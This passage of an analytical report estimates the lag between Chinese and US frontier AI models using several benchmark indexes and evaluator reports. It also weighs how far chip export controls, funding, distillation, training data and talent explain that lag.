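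The average lag is 6.2 months. The lag drops from eight months at 150 points to five at 151 only because GPT-5 barely reached 150, and no US model reached 151 for another three months. The scores are also uncertain. K3's 90% range is 153.9 to 158.2, which would put its lag between about three and seven months.

Epoch AI instead calculates a lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model and counting the time since the leading US model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. In an edition whose newest models date from December 2025, the lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

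This method also counts the wait between Chinese releases. The lag is shortest when a new Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day. K3 was 5.3 months behind at its release, but if no better Chinese model had followed within three months, the lag would have reached 8.3 months. The difference between Epoch AI's seven months and the table's six is therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs are catching up.

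Epoch AI also revises its scores as new results come in. DeepSeek's V3.2 had 144.6 points in the earlier edition and 146.6 in the later one. Two points equal almost two months of progress at the recent pace, so a comparison that mixes editions could easily show a false trend.

### Months and points can move in opposite directions

The gap in points depends on how fast the leaders are improving:

gap in points ≈ lag in months × points the leaders gain per month.

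Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six a year for models that don't reason. A seven-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points at six points a year, while a five-month lag is a gap of 5.8 points at 14 points a year. A lab whose lag shrank from seven months to five as progress sped up in this way would therefore be 2.3 points further behind.

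Between November 2025 and July 2026, Moonshot's models appear to have moved closer to the US frontier in months but further behind in points. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, it was 6.7 months behind OpenAI's o3, the first US model at its level, and 4.4 points behind the best US model of the day. K3 was 5.3 months and at least 5.8 points behind on the same measures. The margins of error are larger than these changes, so the example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions but is weak evidence of a trend. The blogger thezvi describes the same pattern in *On Kimi K3*, writing that K3 trails by fewer months than earlier Chinese models did, but "the months are denser now."

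Percentages are even less informative. Stanford University's AI Index, published in April, put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured a "record-low" 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, also "the lowest on record". These figures cannot all belong to one series, since 6% in June would not be a record low after 2.7% in April.

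A small percentage gap can also correspond to a long lag. K3 scores 155.5 points, only 3.4% below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink that gap to 0.5% without changing the lag in months.

### Is DeepSeek V4 two months behind, or eight?

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the week after its April release and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek estimated a longer lag in that report, writing that V4 trails the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations).

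CAISI uses a simpler version of item response theory, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task but no slopes. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5, released one day earlier, has 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

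The gap varies widely between tests. The table combines results from that evaluation and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | Yes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 32% | 39% |
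| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Mostly not | 79% | 46% | Not reported |

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4-Pro is nearly level with the US models in mathematics and science, so an index that gave more weight to those fields would show a shorter lag. CAISI tested V4-Pro's abstract reasoning only with ARC-AGI-2, so that one set of puzzles strongly influenced the result.

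Epoch AI's index nevertheless closely matches CAISI's findings. V4-Pro scores 149.7 on the index, just below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in capability to GPT-5.2, released six months before it. Epoch AI scores GLM-5.2 one point below GPT-5.2, at a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. The eight-month figure for V4-Pro is therefore more credible than the two months implied by DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks.

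### Kimi K3 came closest

K3 has the best claim of any Chinese model in 2026 to have caught up, at least in some kinds of work. The day after K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building web pages and other parts of software that users see. In this test, people compare two models' output and pick the one they prefer. The Decoder gives K3's rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5, and notes that no Chinese model had led this ranking before. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

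K3 scored 57 on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to the firm's *Kimi K3* (2026). Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3 and Fable 5 came out 37 days before it, so scaling01 puts the lag on this index at 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the preliminary Epoch score.

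The indexes disagree mostly because they measure different things. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems, K3's strongest areas, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index also gives more credit for success on hard benchmarks. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, K3 scored about 39%, while the best US models scored close to 90%.

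K3 was also well behind the best US models at hacking when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre, CAISI, tested it jointly (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven for the strongest models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, which the best US models managed in about half of the cases.

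China has caught up in front-end coding and has nearly caught up in office work, but it still trails in mathematics and hacking. Some commentators nonetheless concluded that it had caught up overall. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". thezvi guessed that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and probably six, which fits the Epoch score better than the headlines do.

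### Do public benchmarks flatter Chinese models?

A lab can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on similar problems, or on the test questions themselves, without making the model much better at anything else. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then 19 days old. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. One would expect such a gap if Z.ai had tuned its model to well-known tests.

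But secrecy explains only part of the pattern. The questions in CTF-Archive-Diamond are public, and the Chinese models did about as badly on them as on PortBench. K3 also scored 1,543 on a private Artificial Analysis benchmark of office tasks, second only to Fable 5's 1,574, though it could not have trained on the questions. A more general explanation is that the easier public tests are nearly saturated. When every good model scores over 90% on a benchmark, even models of very different ability get similar scores.

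K3's result on the office tasks has a different weakness, because the model took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. thezvi adds that Moonshot tested K3 at maximum effort, where it typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. A model that needs much more computation to reach the same score is less useful to a lab that is short of chips.

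The researcher gleech doubts that Chinese models could have matched American ones, partly because Chinese labs are so short of compute. That may be right, but a lag estimated from the compute shortage can't be used as evidence that the shortage matters, because the estimate already assumes that it does.

### What US labs keep to themselves

Release dates understate the American lead if US labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic launched it for a limited group of users on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its Epoch score at 161, which no generally available model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos would make the American date for that score two months earlier.

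The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* uses Mythos to argue that an apparent gap of under two months was actually about six months. This estimate relies on a plausible guess that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing at US labs could add about a month to the lag.

Mythos doesn't change K3's lag, because K3 is far below it and other US models had reached K3's level by early February. It matters more for estimating how long Chinese labs will take to reach the current US level. Scaling01 extends each lab's past trend and expects Moonshot to reach 161 points around 23 December 2026 and Z.ai around the end of that month. That would be eight months after GPT-5.5 Pro and ten months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos. The trend for all Chinese models together gives a later date, 7 March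 2027.

### Can the evaluators be trusted?

CAISI has an interest in finding that China is behind but catching up. The page for its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, describes the agency as a key part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI." CAISI also tested US models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, whereas ordinary users get versions that refuse more requests.

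On the other hand, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4-Pro's results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5% to 10%. It probably would not have done this if it had wanted the Chinese models to do badly.

British tests of hacking ability found a somewhat shorter lag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best openly downloadable models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. British and American testers reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

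### What six months means in task length

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If Chinese models follow the same path with a delay, the ratio between the two horizons is

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

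A seven-month lag, Epoch AI's average since 2023, gives a ratio of 2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8. The current best estimate of six months gives 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2. The table shows what these ratios would mean when the best US model can complete half of the tasks that take a person 24 hours.

| Lag | US horizon ÷ Chinese horizon | Chinese horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 11 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 7.6 hours |
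| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.1 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.2 hours |

If the horizon doubled every 7.2 months, the same six-month lag would make the tasks Chinese models can complete only 1.8 times shorter. A constant lag in months therefore means a larger gap in task length when progress is faster.

Estimating the current lag from METR's tests requires extrapolation, because METR has tested few Chinese models. In 2025 METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024, which put them roughly six to nine months behind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases for lack of capacity. The LessWrong forum post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* noted in spring 2026 that METR's newer dataset included no Chinese models.

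That post also argues that a Chinese model can match an American one by trying each task twice, and still cost less. A model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in two independent attempts 75% of the time. But the user has to be able to tell which attempt worked, and a model often fails both times for the same reason. Running every task twice also doubles the compute needed, and Chinese labs say they are short of compute.

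### Is the lag shrinking?

| Source | What it compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | DeepSeek's mid-2025 models, software tasks | 2025 | Roughly 6 to 9 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model on each day since 2023 | To December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of open models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
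| scaling01 | Kimi K3, preliminary Epoch score | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Most of these estimates are well below the 12 to 18 months that Liang reportedly gave his investors in May, and they point to a slight narrowing up to July 2026. Epoch AI found an even shorter lag for the best open models, most of which are Chinese, averaging four months since January 2026. That average is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own scores, which show that a Chinese model took eight months to match GPT-5, so Epoch AI presumably matched the models differently. The same page reports a gap of eight points, or about seven months at the recent pace of progress.

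The lag since July is less clear. If K3 had still been the best Chinese model in early December, the lag would have been ten months. It was probably shorter, because Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all released stronger models in the autumn. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a forecast that the lag could grow to nine months. Six months remains the best single estimate, and anything from four to nine is plausible.

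The lag has stayed near half a year since 2023, which is evidence against the idea that efficiency would soon let Chinese labs catch up. At Epoch AI's growth rates, a lab with about a quarter of its rivals' effective compute would be expected to trail them by six months (13.8^0.5 ≈ 3.7). But other shortages could cause the same delay, so the lag alone doesn't show why Chinese labs are behind.

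## Could something other than chips explain the lag?

Lack of money could account for much of the six-month lag, though it is hard to separate from the lack of chips. Poor training data, a thinner supply of experienced researchers and Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases probably add to it. Distillation shortens the lag, so it may have hidden part of how far scarce compute sets Chinese labs back.

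### Do Chinese companies lack money or chips?

China's AI buildout is 15% to 20% as large as America's, according to *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report by Rhodium Group, a firm that researches the Chinese economy. Rhodium expected Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States.

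That gap is large enough to explain the whole lag. If compute is proportional to spending, the American side has about 5.8 times as much compute. At Epoch AI's growth rates, a 5.8-fold shortfall means a delay of about eight months (log 5.8 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 0.67 of a year). But a company can spend little because it lacks money or because nobody will sell it chips.

Chinese AI spending jumped when more chips came on the market, whereas it would hardly have changed if money were the limit. Rhodium Group finds that Tencent invested less in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, while Alibaba could make its own and had better access to data centres abroad. In 2026 SMIC produced more chips and H200s became easier to get, and the growth of Chinese AI investment rose from 33% to a planned 103%. Tencent's third-quarter capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan, up 527% on a year earlier (Zheng, 2026,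 *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that advanced compute had become less available to every Chinese company, whether the company rented it abroad or built its own. He said this would affect training and that Tencent's next model might take longer. Tencent was spending six times as much as a year earlier, so it had not run out of money. Lau may have been preparing investors for a late model, but he also said that Chinese chips could fully support inference, which makes a chip shortage a weaker excuse.

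Even so, money is getting tighter. The table uses Rhodium's figures for three Chinese companies (Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) and five American ones (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for investment.

| | Three Chinese companies | Five American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, 2025 | 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion) | $191 billion |
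| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | −16 billion yuan (about −$2 billion) | $14 billion |

The American companies covered the difference by raising a net $163 billion of debt in those six months. Chinese companies depend more on bank loans and selling shares, so a fall in the stock market would hurt them sooner. Rhodium expects state money to keep going mainly to chips rather than frontier labs. Tencent's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*, but the company still plans to spend at about the same rate through 2027.

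Startups have had much less money than Tencent. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese labs could still legally rent the best Nvidia chips abroad that year, so MiniMax and Z.ai could probably have got more compute with more money, despite the export controls. The extra compute would have been expensive. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 a few weeks later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At the lower price, renting 50,000 of them for a year would cost over $3 billion.

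In 2025, money probably limited startups as much as chips did. In 2026, chips were a tighter limit than money for Tencent, and for DeepSeek after its funding round. The two shortages also worsen each other, because a lab that can't get chips serves fewer customers, earns less and has a weaker case for raising money from investors. Money also doesn't reliably predict which Chinese lab does best, since Moonshot had the best Chinese model in July even though Tencent is far richer.

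### Who has accused whom of distillation?

American labs say that Chinese labs have trained on their models' answers without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a report on 10 September, Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot again and tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot (Constantin, *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

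Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. In the best-known reply, in July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian said that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". Other release dates put the gap at 37 days, which is still much too short for pretraining but long enough to affect the last stages of training.

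The Chinese government rejected the claim about K3 and said the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). At a private meeting in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters, whose report appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

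Outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts, and both accusers compete with Moonshot, but the two companies reached similar conclusions from separate records. OpenAI's evidence has little bearing on K3. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity OpenAI saw to the first week of July, less than two weeks before K3's release. If Moonshot gained anything from that campaign, it would show up mainly in K3.1 Pro or K4.

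### Did distillation hide the cost of scarce compute?

Distillation can't explain why Chinese models are behind, because training a model on a stronger model's answers brings it closer to the stronger one. Without distillation, Chinese models might be further behind. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of compute like distillation because they can reuse one expensive answer from an American model many times.

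Opinions differ widely on how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, also told Congress that distillation does not fully explain Chinese labs' progress, since they publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.

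Epoch AI guessed, with little confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. Part of the evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of that project, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in data. The effect weakens as the student model shrinks. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

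If distillation multiplies a lab's effective compute by three, it saves about five months (log 3 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 0.42 of a year), and without it the lag would have been eleven months instead of six. If the gain is twofold, distillation saves just over three months, and without it the lag would have been about nine months, the same as the forecast that appeared in late November.

Both figures are probably too high for 2026. The researcher natolambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation matters less as labs do more reinforcement learning. He also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have influenced K3 or GLM-5.2. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that distillation helps, but less than claimed, and that losing it wouldn't severely hamper Chinese labs.

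American labs have since made distillation harder. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's own staff tried to extract reasoning its models are meant to keep hidden, they succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Determined outsiders may succeed more often than a company's own testers.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so this improvement was too late to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its target that month. If safeguards did hold up Z.ai, as one of Reuters' sources said, they were earlier and presumably weaker ones. Moonshot was also slowed, according to a person familiar with the company, and began using models from Google and Meta instead. A lab that can switch teacher models this quickly loses less than one would expect from the arithmetic above.

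Distillation therefore probably hid some of the effect of scarce compute, perhaps two or three months of lag at the labs that relied on it most. If so, the lag should grow as safeguards against distillation improve, even if those labs keep every chip they have. That growth would look like a late effect of the chip controls, and it would partly be one, because a lab with more compute could generate more training material with its own models.

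### Is the problem training data?

China has no real industry that supplies AI labs with expert data, according to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, which draws on visits to most of the leading labs. American labs pay specialist companies millions of dollars for examples that software engineers and consultants have written or graded. Researchers at one Chinese lab said they had tried local suppliers and found the quality too poor to be worth the time.

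On this account, distillation is mainly a shortcut to data. Independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need it most, while labs inside big companies can use data on how their parent company's customers behave. Liang's complaint that annotation was too expensive for DeepSeek fits this account. In the leaked transcript, he says annotation costs as much in China as in the United States, especially at the high end (Momentum Works).

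A data shortage should hurt most in work where people have to judge the answers, such as writing reports or giving advice, and less in mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. K3's scores were nearly the reverse. It almost matched the best American model on office tasks but trailed far behind in research-level mathematics. A shortage of compute for large models and long reinforcement learning runs fits this pattern better than a data shortage does. The comparison is rough, though, because good mathematics problems are also scarce and a lab can choose to concentrate on office work.

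The data problem is also easier to fix than the chip shortage. Annotation is a low-margin business with few barriers to entry, so Interconnected expects Chinese suppliers to appear once labs are willing to pay. Liang expected this to take about a year from May 2026. Problems with annotation probably explain part of the lag in 2026, but they will be a poor explanation if the lag is the same at the end of 2027.

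### Talent, and too many labs

American labs pay researchers much more than Chinese labs do. Epoch AI estimates that the typical salary for a junior researcher is around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salary is about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

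Chinese labs are closer to their American rivals than the difference in compute suggests, though partly because of distillation. If weaker researchers were the main cause of the lag, Chinese labs would get less out of each chip and be further behind than that difference suggests. China also has many good researchers. Chan notes that their share at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, reached as much as half in 2022. Liang expected the talent shortage to last only two or three years and thought it had already eased. The lack of people willing to take very risky bets, which Yao described in January, may last longer, but it is hard to measure.

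China may lose more by spreading its chips over many companies. Liang counted perhaps three American companies building foundation models and "far too many" in China, all doing the same work. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, split equally among three labs, and China has 20. If three Chinese labs split the 20 equally, each has a fifth of an American lab's compute and trails by about seven months. If ten labs split it, each has a seventeenth and trails by 13 months.

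The actual division is less equal than that, and the duplication is less wasteful than it looks because the labs publish much of what they learn. For example, Z.ai adopted a method that DeepSeek had developed for processing long texts with less computation. But mergers could shorten the lag without more chips, so fragmentation is one of its causes. Fragmentation also makes a national shortage worse, since it leaves each of the ten labs with fewer chips. Liang expects only three or four serious competitors to remain.

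### How much of the shortage is Beijing's doing?

Beijing restricts imports of Nvidia's H200 to help Chinese chipmakers, so some of the scarcity would exist whatever Washington did next. It could be a large part. If each of the ten or so companies that Washington had cleared by May 2026 had received 100,000 H200s, the number it allowed ByteDance and Tencent, China would have gained about a million H100-equivalents, against 1.3 to 2.7 million from the year's whole output of Chinese brands. (American limits on where the chips could go, and Nvidia's own supply, might have kept the number well below a million.)

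But Beijing began to discourage these purchases only in 2025, and Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. Beijing's limits also don't explain why Chinese companies lack Blackwells, which Washington won't let them import, or why they can rent less compute abroad. Lau complained about both, and renting abroad also depends on American rules.

Beijing's policy is partly a response to the American controls. According to Chan, they sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. The remote-access rule has probably strengthened that priority, as experts said it adds to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips faster (Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026)). Without the controls, Beijing would have had much less reason to keep Nvidia out.

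### The best case that efficiency won

People who think efficiency defeated the controls have better evidence in late 2026 than they had after R1. American labs have around ten times as much compute as the Chinese startups, or twenty times by Liang's estimate, but lead by only about six months. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen and that well-known American developers build products on Chinese models.

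Scarcity has also kept pushing labs to develop new methods. Moonshot built a model that handles texts of up to a million tokens with far less computation and memory, and released K2 Thinking in a 4-bit number format, which takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one. Z.ai's looped design for GLM-5.4 is another example. Tencent reports that Chinese chips now produce far more tokens than it thought possible a year ago.

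Chan adds that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government than about being first to human-level AI. If efficient models on Chinese chips are good enough for that, the controls have failed to stop what Beijing cares about most, and a six-month lead at the frontier matters much less.

The contrast between a tenfold gap in compute and a six-month gap in ability is weaker evidence than it looks, because an equally efficient lab with a tenth of the compute would be only ten or eleven months behind. A six-month lag corresponds to a 3.7-fold gap in effective compute. Chinese labs' combined gain over American ones from better methods, copying and distillation is therefore equivalent to about 2.7 times as much compute (10 ÷ 3.7), or 5.4 times if Liang's twentyfold figure is right. That is an impressive gain, but they would have needed a factor of ten or twenty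 to make up for the whole shortage.

| American advantage in compute | Expected lag with equal efficiency | Gain needed to bring it down to six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 1.3-fold |
| 10-fold | 10.5 months | 2.7-fold |
| 20-fold | 14 months | 5.4-fold |

The result depends on how fast effective compute grew. If it grew eightfold a year instead of 13.8-fold, a six-month lag would mean a 2.8-fold gap in effective compute, and the gain at a tenfold disadvantage would be 3.5-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Chinese labs would have offset more of their chip disadvantage, but not all of it.

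Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference through better methods, but it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this. It reasons that labs with more compute can copy what smaller labs publish and also run more of the experiments that produce new methods. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs. Copying takes time too, and a team of academics needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to train a new model with it, which might take three months.

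Downloads are also a doubtful measure of success, because nobody can download the best American models, and people choose Chinese ones partly because they are free or cheap. But the case for efficiency is strong for everyday use. Tencent's president said that Chinese chips are enough for inference, and in that market the controls have lost much of their effect. The case is incomplete even there, since DeepSeek had begun turning away free users three days before he said this. It fails for frontier training, because Chinese companies with money to spend say they need more advanced chips and can't get them.

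### What would Chinese labs have done with unrestricted chips?

Without export controls, Chinese labs would almost certainly have bought far more of Nvidia's best chips, trained larger models sooner and run more experiments. They would also have had less reason to work on saving compute or to put up with Huawei's software. The effect on the lag depends on how much extra compute they could have paid for. The next table starts from a six-month lag and holds everything else constant.

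| Compute relative to what the labs actually had | Lag |
|---|---|
| The same | 6 months |
| 1.5 times | 4.1 months |
| 2 times | 2.8 months |
| 3 times | 1 month |

For a while, some labs could have rented much more compute than the last row shows. The $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised would rent about 117,000 B300s for a year at $7.19 an hour each, or over 290,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 20,000 that Liang had in May. But orders that large would have pushed prices up, and the money would have run out after a year. Most startups had much less money than DeepSeek.

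Rhodium's figures suggest that money would soon have become the limit for the industry as a whole. Companies whose free cash flow is already negative could hardly have tripled their spending, though each yuan would have bought more compute than it does now. A gain of 1.5 to 2 times seems most likely, which would have put Chinese labs three or four months behind instead of six, but this is a guess. It could be too low, because Nvidia can't meet world demand and every chip it sold to China would have been one fewer for an American lab. It could also be too high, because labs with plenty of chips might have been slower to find the methods they now depend on.

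The answer is less certain over longer periods. Chan thinks the controls may eventually speed up Chinese chipmaking. If they do, a China with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips might have better models in 2026 but a much weaker Huawei in 2032.

It would help to have a natural experiment, in which outside events left some labs with chips and otherwise similar labs without them, but all the candidates have flaws. The first broad export controls came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is no earlier period in which American and Chinese chatbots competed with equal access to chips. Moonshot rented many Nvidia chips abroad and built the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier, as one would expect if chips are the constraint. But it may have rented so many because it was already more ambitious than its rivals.

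The French lab Mistral can buy any chip it can afford, but Epoch AI still counts it among the labs that are relatively short of compute, so access to chips is not enough without money. Mistral's case doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done with the same access, though, because the two labs differ in too many other ways.

The effects of changes in chip supply during 2026 are no easier to isolate. When H200s reached Tencent in August, the company was also adding Chinese chips and spending at a record rate. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, and a day later OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out the company's stronger safeguards. Largely the same labs may lose their rented chips and their best source of training data at the same time.
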